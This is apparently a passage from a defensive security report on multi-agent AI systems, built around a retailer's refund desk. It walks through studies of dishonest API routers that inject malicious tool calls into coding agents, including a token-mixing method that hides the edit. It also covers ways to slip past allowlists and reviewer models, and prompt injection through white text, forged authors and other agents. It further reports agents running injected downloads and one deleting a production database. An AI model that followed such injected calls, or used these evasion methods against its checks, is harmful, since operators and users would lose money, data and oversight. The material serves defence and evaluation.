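*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what coding agents do with an altered answer, which counting dishonest API routers doesn't show. The researchers put their own router between models and four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running malicious code, writing faulty code, stealing data and installing harmful software. In each run, an agent worked on one of three real bug reports and the researchers inserted one malicious call, giving 1,200 runs per setting.

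They altered the answers in four ways:

1. They replaced the model's whole answer with the malicious call.
2. They left the answer intact and added the malicious call at the end.
3. They inserted the call and had a language model rewrite the explanation to fit it.
4. They generated a new answer word by word, so that the call and its explanation came out together.

In the fourth method, the API router runs the model twice in parallel. One copy sees only the task, and the other also sees the real answer, the malicious call and an instruction to include it. The API router chooses each next token from a mixture of their probabilities:

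p = 0.75 × p(with the instruction) + 0.25 × p(task only)

If the instructed copy assigns a probability of 0.90 to a token that starts a download command and the other copy assigns it 0.02, the mixture assigns it 0.68. The malicious call is likely to appear, and a reviewer can't find a place where someone edited the text.

No agent blocked any malicious call under any of the four methods. Fu and colleagues first used settings that let agents act without asking, which they describe as common practice. They then tried other built-in configurations, ten in all, and again no agent blocked anything. One of these was Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent may only read. Claude Code enforces that limit through its prompt, so it restricts the model but not a tool call that somebody adds after the model has answered. Some configurations have a second model review each action, but those requests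 went through the same API router, which could have altered the verdicts too.

In one run, the agent was investigating a false warning from SQLFluff, a program that checks database code. On the fourth turn, the altered answer contained an instruction to download a script from the internet and run it. The agent did so without any prior review.

Users would probably not have noticed from the results. Depending on the model behind Claude Code, the agent's success rate on its real task fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, and runs took up to about two extra turns on average.

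Fu and colleagues' figure of zero excludes Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks the user for permission, because they wanted to test automatic safeguards. They counted a defence as successful only if it stopped the call before it ran, so a model that warned the user afterwards would still have scored zero. They also wrote the malicious calls by hand, used only three tasks and ran each combination once. An agent that runs any well-formed call it receives will score zero by design, so the small number of tasks matters less for this result than for the tests of added defences.

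### How well checks on the calls worked

In both studies, the researchers also tested checks on each tool call before it runs. Liu and colleagues built a policy gate, ordinary code that allows or denies each action by fixed rules. Their gate blocked commands that downloaded from unlisted domains or installed unlisted packages. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the gate stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless commands.

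The package list is important because an attack can use an approved domain. One attack changes "requests", the name of a popular Python library, to "reqeusts" in an install instruction. The command still uses the normal package index, so a gate that checks only domains allows it.

Attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time. They put their code on an approved domain, or placed a script on the computer and had a harmless-looking command run it later. A second check, which scored each call for suspicious features, flagged 89% of plain injections but only about half of the disguised ones. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls.

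Fu and colleagues tested a similar allowlist of domains and packages. They also tested four models as reviewers, this time sending the reviewers' requests straight to the model providers rather than through the API router. The ranges cover the four ways of altering an answer.

| Check | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls as a share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
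| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

The last column gives the share of blocked calls that were harmless, which is different from the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless calls that were blocked. When the researchers replaced whole answers, for example, the allowlist blocked 419 malicious calls and 231 harmless ones, so 36% of its blocks were mistakes. An operator who investigated every block would spend much of the time on false alarms.

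The two allowlists performed so differently mainly because they faced different attacks. Liu and colleagues' samples changed a download address or a package name, the two things their gate inspected. Many of Fu and colleagues' samples changed neither. A call that writes a subtle bug into a file needs no new domain or package, so an allowlist would not block it. The system also never sent the reviewers calls that edited an existing file. Such edits made up 49 of the 400 samples, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed about 12%.

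For the support desk, a gate therefore protects only against the harms its rules describe. It doesn't stop the refund to account 48213 because, as with the buggy file, every part of the refund is permitted.

Neither check can show that the model wrote the call. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that no mechanism compares what the client receives with what the model produced. Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their answers, much as mail servers sign email, so the agent could detect any change. At the time of writing, they knew of no major provider that signed tool calls. A signature wouldn't stop an API router from copying credentials it reads in the traffic.

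### From API routers to compromised models

Like a dishonest API router, a compromised packager supplies text that someone with more permissions acts on. A tampered model could use the same triggers as such a router, behaving well for its first 50 work orders or altering only orders above €50, so a short test before the retailer starts using it would find nothing. Checks that evaluate the request itself, such as the policy gate, apply to work orders as well as tool calls.

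Some of the findings about API routers don't carry over to the packager's model. The share of dishonest routers reflects how some businesses behave, so it isn't evidence of how often a model will be compromised. An API router also reads every credential in the traffic, while the packager's model sees only what the retailer puts in its input.

Signatures would also help less. A signed answer proves that the provider's model wrote it, but if that model has a hidden flaw or is following an injected instruction, the harmful work order it writes will have a valid signature. Signing protects a work order only on its way to the executor, after the packager has written it.

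Another difference is that the coding agents received finished commands and ran them, while the executor's model has to turn the packager's description into a tool call. That model might refuse or detect a contradiction. How far the retailer can rely on this depends on how readily models accept one another's output.

None of the four methods works through a router that returns only a queue name, because each needs an output that can contain a tool call. The attacker can still misroute the email.

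The retailer could lose this protection if it connected all three models to their providers through the same API router. The API router's operator could then ignore the queue names and add a refund call directly to the executor's answers. If the retailer wants the convenience of an API router, it can use one for the router's model and connect the executor straight to the provider. This protects against a dishonest operator, but the packager can still influence the executor as much as before.

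### Whether agents trust other agents more

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested whether models are more willing to run malicious software when another agent asks. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, sent the same hidden program to 18 models by three routes:

- In a direct attack, the user's own message told an agent with command-line access to decode and run the program. Seventeen models did.
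- In a document attack, an honest user asked a question, and the agent found the instruction as white text in a document. Fifteen models ran the program.
- In an attack through another agent, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which had the command-line access. All 18 models ran it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models resisted the document but obeyed the other agent, which passed on the command without any trick wording. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

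The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions and return the output, so the models may have complied because of that job description rather than because the instructions came from another AI. The researchers didn't report a test in which a person gave the same instructions to an agent with the same job.

Their scoring also doesn't show how often each attack worked. They tried six wordings up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a model that obeyed 10% of the time would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85% chance of obeying at least once. A score of 18 out of 18 models is therefore compatible with models that usually refuse.

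In contrast to earlier results, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections into a six-agent system succeeded more often when they arrived in a tool's output (43%) than in another agent's message (31%). Attacks through the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, succeeded 28% of the time but did the most damage per success.

Whether an agent follows an injected instruction seems to depend partly on where the text appears. In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when the instruction was in a project's documentation as when it was elsewhere. When an injection failed against GPT-4o, the model ignored the text 81.3% of the time and openly refused only 0.7% of the time. An operator who relies on agents to report suspicious instructions will therefore hear about very few of them.

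According to *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models also rely too much on other agents' opinions on matters of fact, even when those opinions contradict information the models already have. They make poor use of each agent's record and rely on superficial cues instead. If the packager was wrong about its first ten customers, the executor's model may still rely on the eleventh work order as much as it did on the first.

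The evidence doesn't settle whether models generally trust agents more than documents, but the support desk's designer doesn't need an answer, because the retailer built the executor to follow work orders. Telling the executor to be suspicious might help it catch an odd request, but the order for account 48213 contains nothing odd. Neither the executor's model nor an employee could tell from the text that the packager chose the wrong account.

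### Summaries that mislead people

A component can also use the permissions of people who rely on its output. Suppose an employee must approve every refund above €100 and bases her decision on a summary the packager writes. If the summary reads "Charged twice for a €240 coffee machine, both payments confirmed", she will probably approve the refund. The packager can therefore cause a refund that requires her authority without having access to her account.

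*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents that ask for permission before they run a command. The attacker forges a comment's author information so that a malicious command appears to come from the project's maintainer. The agent then explains to its user why it should apply the maintainer's fix and asks for approval. The paper concludes that the user is likely to agree. That is a reasonable guess, but the attack doesn't show how many users would approve.

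The attack works because the user and the agent rely on the same false fact. The agent's explanation repeats what it has read, so the agent isn't lying. A fuller explanation would give the user more text based on the forged name.

A correct answer can also mislead. In Lupinacci and colleagues' document attack, every model that ran the malicious program also answered the user's question correctly. A user who asked about a company's financial report received an accurate answer and saw no sign that the agent had given an attacker access to the computer, so a user who judged the agent by its answers would have trusted it.

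Omissions are probably harder to notice than false statements, because a missing sentence gives the reader nothing to question. One type of attack in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* makes a model leave out information that its document should contain. If the packager omits a customer's report of an electric shock from its weekly summary, a manager may keep selling the kettle that caused the shock.

A polished explanation doesn't always help an attacker. When Fu and colleagues rewrote the explanation to match the malicious call, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's block rate was 6.5 percentage points lower than when they only added the call. The other three reviewers' results changed by less than three points, and two improved. The researchers had told the reviewers to judge what a call would do, not how it looked. They didn't test people, who may find a good explanation more persuasive.

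The same principle can help the employee who approves refunds. Ordinary code can fetch the payments from the shop's records and show them beside the packager's summary. If the records show only one payment of €240, she doesn't need to judge how convincing the text is. The customer's original email should be one click away, shown as plain text to guard against data leaks through images, as in EchoLeak.

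Facts that exist only in the emails are harder to verify. An employee could compare a random sample of summaries with the originals. If the packager distorts 5% of them and she checks 60, her chance of finding at least one distorted summary is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But a packager that serves a dishonest seller might distort only the complaints about that seller, perhaps one summary in a thousand. A sample of 60 would then have about a 6% chance of including one. The retailer can improve the chance of detection by checking the emails where a false summary would do the most harm, such as every email that contains "shock", "burn" or "fire". Ordinary code can select these emails before the packager reads them.

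## Checks made by the executor before it acts

The executor is the last component that can stop the refund to account 48213, but so far it has carried out any well-formed work order. It can instead treat a work order as a request from a component that may be mistaken or compromised, and decide whether to grant it using information the packager can't alter. These checks belong in ordinary code between the executor's model and its tools.

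### Five checks on one refund

Suppose the retailer splits "refund" into two action types, "refund duplicate payment" and "refund faulty item", so that code can compare each claim with the shop's records. The forged work order asks for a duplicate payment of €79 on account 48213. The code checks it in this order:

1. Format. The code rejects unlisted action types, malformed amounts and fields it doesn't recognise. The forged order is well formed and passes.
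2. Origin. The code confirms that the order came from the packager, that nobody changed it in the queue, and that the executor hasn't already carried it out. The attacker controls the packager's program, so the order passes.
3. The original user's rights. The order names the email it answers, and the code gets the sender's address from the mail system. The customer wrote from her office, and no account has that address, so the code sends her a link and asks her to log in. She logs in to account 20417. The order names 48213, so the code rejects it.
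4. Limits on arguments. The code would have looked for two payments for the same purchase. Account 48213 shows only one, so the order would have failed here too.
5. Review. An employee approves every refund above €100. This one is for €79, so no employee would have seen it.

The login link must go to the address that sent the email. If the code sent it to the address on file for account 48213, the attacker would receive it and could confirm his own refund.

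The guidance from Amazon Web Services and SANS also applies the third check to reading. As Help Net Security summarises it, an agent shouldn't be able to fetch a record that the person it acts for couldn't open in the company's normal application. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks who sent each message to an agent. In five of nine test scenarios, an attacker impersonated the agent's owner, and the gateway blocked all five. A rule that checked only a tool's arguments couldn't have distinguished those requests from the owner's.

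An attacker who knows the five checks can write to the shop from his own account and have the compromised packager claim that his grinder arrived broken. The account matches the sender, the records show one payment of €79 and no earlier refund, and the amount is too small for review. The order passes every check and the executor pays. The executor can confirm from the records that he bought a grinder, but not that it's broken. He could have told the same lie without compromising the packager, but then the packager might have asked him for a photo.

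### A policy gate and one of its rules

A policy gate can make the third and fourth checks. The retailer's rule for duplicate payments might be:

```
allow refund_duplicate(case, payment, amount) if
    payment.account == verified_account(case)
    and number_of_payments(payment.purchase) == 2
    and refunds_so_far(payment.purchase) == 0
    and amount == payment.amount
    and amount <= 100.00
otherwise deny
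```

Here `verified_account` returns the account the customer logged in to or the one the mail system matched to the sender. The packager supplies the case, the payment and the amount, but the gate looks up everything it compares them with. A separate rule sends larger refunds to an employee.

A gate also has to handle missing information safely. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) distinguish rules that block an action while a condition holds from rules that block it until a condition holds. If the refund records are unavailable, a rule that blocks payment if the records show an earlier refund will let the payment through, while a rule that blocks payment until the records confirm there was no earlier refund will stop it. Their gate ignores the agent's own claims and accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. At the support desk, the user is a customer who may be lying,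 so the retailer should accept facts only from its records.

### Who writes the rules

The support desk has only a few actions, so the retailer's programmers can write all its rules by hand. A general-purpose agent may have dozens of tools and a different job every hour, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task. The model reads the user's request and lists the tools and arguments the task needs. Ordinary code then blocks any call that isn't on the list.

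In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task in the email is to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, so the model proposes to allow more tools. An SMT solver, a program that can compare logical conditions exactly, finds that the new policy permits more than the old one, so the change needs approval. When the agent finds the right Slack recipient, the model limits posts to that person, and this narrower policy takes effect automatically. If an injected message later leads the model to propose allowing outgoing email, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

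With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Yu, Kim and Choi report that Progent also reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 79.4% to 76.3%. Xu and colleagues found a drop of nearly 16 points in tests with smaller models.

Progent's main tests approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded, but Shi, He and colleagues assumed this reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

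NOMOS takes its rules from an organisation's written policy instead of the user's request. A language model translates the policy into rules once, before the agent starts work. Yu, Kim and Choi compared the two systems on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same 26-billion-parameter model to run the agent and write the rules.

| Defence | Source of the rules | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
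|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | each user's request | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | the bank's written policy | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Yu, Kim and Choi work for the company that developed NOMOS. The test has only 16 user tasks, so the difference between the two systems on tasks without an attack could be due to chance.

Their explanation for the attacks that got past Progent is convincing, though. Twelve of the 16 involved two requests to pay a bill. In one, the user asked only to pay it like last month. Neither request named the recipient's account, so a model working from the request couldn't write a rule that limited payment to the right account. The bank's policy allows payments only to people the user has named or already paid, however the user words the request.

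The same rule blocks legitimate payments to new recipients. *NOMOS* reports that the gate reduced task completion by up to 76 percentage points in AgentDojo's other environments, mainly where ordinary tasks use names or addresses that the agent finds while reading. In *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of payees reduced completion from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate first payment. Both models in that test resisted every attack without the gateway, so the list had no measured benefit.

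In eight of 288 attacked runs, NOMOS also let the agent send an injected payment to someone already in the account's history, which the policy allows. Like the claim about the broken grinder, these payments were plausible and met every condition in the rules.

Rules that a model writes need testing before anyone relies on them. In one case, the instruction was to identify the customer before doing anything, and the model wrote a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers. In another, a policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. NOMOS finds the first kind of mistake by comparing each rule with the list of tools. It finds the second by replaying old conversations. In the successful ones, the faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.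 When Yu, Kim and Choi switched off the comparison with the tool list, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for a shop couldn't work.

The choice of gate may matter less when people write the rules. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), Progent with handwritten policies and the paper's own gate both stopped every attack on AgentDojo, and completed 59.7% and 58.8% of banking tasks under attack, respectively. Elsewhere in the paper's tests, four failures came from an incomplete policy. A retailer with a small desk is therefore probably better off paying a programmer to write and test a few rules than buying a more sophisticated gate.

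### What a signature proves

The origin check can use a digital signature. The packager's program holds a private key and uses it to sign the whole work order, including the order number and the email it answers. The executor's code verifies the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the account number while the order is in the queue, the signature no longer matches. The order number lets the executor reject a second copy of the same order.

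A valid signature proves only that someone with the packager's key signed this exact text. If the packager's model follows the instructions in the white text and orders a year of refunds, the packager's program signs those orders like any others. The orders then pass the origin check, so the limits on arguments have to stop them.

The retailer is better protected if the mail system also signs a record of each email's sender and matching account. The executor can then compare the packager's order with a record the packager couldn't have written. A deceived packager could still misstate what the customer wants, but the executor would catch an order for the wrong account.

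### API routers in attested hardware

A signature gives no information about the program that used the key, but attested hardware can give some. The program runs in an enclave, an isolated environment that the rest of the machine can't read or change, even if an attacker controls the operating system. The hardware issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the code the enclave loaded.

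*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, published in June 2026, uses attestation to stop the operator of an API router from reading or rewriting traffic. Its design, AEGIS, puts only the code that handles the text in an enclave and leaves accounts and billing on the operator's ordinary machine. It works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code and records the release in a public log.
2. The client, or a coding agent working for the client, reviews the 851 lines that relay the traffic, builds the program, and stores its hash.
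3. At the start of each session, a small program on the client's side requests an attestation. It sends no text until the hash matches and the attestation covers the connection in use.
4. The enclave forwards each request unchanged to a provider on a list built into the published code, and returns the answer unchanged.

The paper assumes that the operator is malicious and controls everything outside the enclave, but that the hardware, the model and its provider are trustworthy. In the tests, an ordinary API router could rewrite tool calls, swap software packages, restrict these changes to chosen requests and copy credentials. AEGIS blocked all four attacks. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, and earlier research has reconstructed text from such traces.

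AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without the enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for 2.0. The total rose to 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request. Opening a session took a further 12 milliseconds. A model call takes about a second, so few users would notice the delay on ordinary requests.

Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless, so the protection also depends on the client's review. In a test with ten flaws planted in the relay, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

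If the support desk used an API router, AEGIS would prevent the router's operator from adding a refund call to the executor's answers. The retailer could also run the packager in an enclave, which would let the executor confirm that nobody had changed the packager's program or model since the review. But an unmodified packager can still follow instructions written in white text in an email. AEGIS doesn't address that problem either, because its threat model excludes cases where the model itself produces a harmful tool call.

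### How well people review actions

The fifth check sends costly or irreversible actions to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to classify each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

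Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than an employee handling real money. But the commands were plainly dangerous, while a false refund order may contain nothing suspicious. The automated check may not do as well on subtler attacks either, since the reviewer models in Fu and colleagues' study blocked only about 39–64% of malicious calls.

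People seem to become less attentive over months as well as within a session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study didn't measure its quality directly.

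*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had skipped review by letting the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

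### What a reviewer needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how the content of an approval request affects people's decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note makes the agent copy invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

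Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of request and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
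| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Seeing the exact arguments helped, but people approved fewer unsafe actions when they could also see the original instructions and what had happened before. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People who were told the consequence still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. The volunteers saw only correct statements, but in practice a program would have to find the violations, and it detected 89.2% of them in a separate test.

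For a large refund at the support desk, ordinary code could write: "This pays €240 to account 48213. The person who requested it logged in to account 20417." An employee could then see that the accounts differ without comparing two records. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests telling reviewers whether they can undo an action, so the page could add that the shop can cancel the refund until noon tomorrow.

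The retailer should keep the number of reviews small. If 20 of the desk's 400 daily refunds exceed €100, an employee can review them all in 40 minutes, spending two minutes on each. The retailer can also use Anthropic's method to measure the employee's attention: occasionally insert a forged order that pays nothing and record whether the employee approves it.

### Limiting losses when a check fails

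The payment service can hold each refund for 24 hours before sending the money, so that someone who notices a mistake can cancel it. The customer database can keep the old version of every record the executor changes. The executor must not be able to shorten the hold or delete the old versions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Guidance summarised by Help Net Security recommends storing backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them.

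Some losses can't be undone, so the retailer also needs a limit on total refunds per day. If the desk normally refunds about €12,000 a day, the payment service could stop automatic refunds at €15,000. A compromised packager that nobody noticed for five days could then cost at most €75,000. With only the €100 cap on each refund, 400 refunds a day could cost €200,000 over the same period.

The limit has to cover all refunds together. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker can split a forbidden transfer into smaller steps, each of which passes a check that ignores the earlier steps. The payment service therefore has to keep a running total, and check and update it in one operation. Otherwise, if two refund requests arrive together, the service could check both against the old total and approve both when the limit allowed only one.

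A daily limit alone would let an attacker take €15,000 in the first few minutes after midnight. If the service also allows at most 40 automatic refunds of up to €100 each in any 60 minutes, reaching the daily limit takes at least three hours, which gives staff a chance to notice. The same guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. Help Net Security presents this as practitioners' advice and cites no test of how well it works.

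An attacker can also exploit these limits, for example by sending enough false claims to use up the day's total, so that honest customers have to wait for their refunds. The retailer can reduce the harm by passing further orders to an employee instead of rejecting them, and by setting a separate limit for each action type.

The 24-hour hold does little against the customer who falsely says his grinder is broken, because he has no reason to report the mistake. The retailer could allow each account one automatic refund for a faulty item per year and require a photo or a return after that. The customer could still keep one free grinder per account, but he would have to buy each additional one from a new account.
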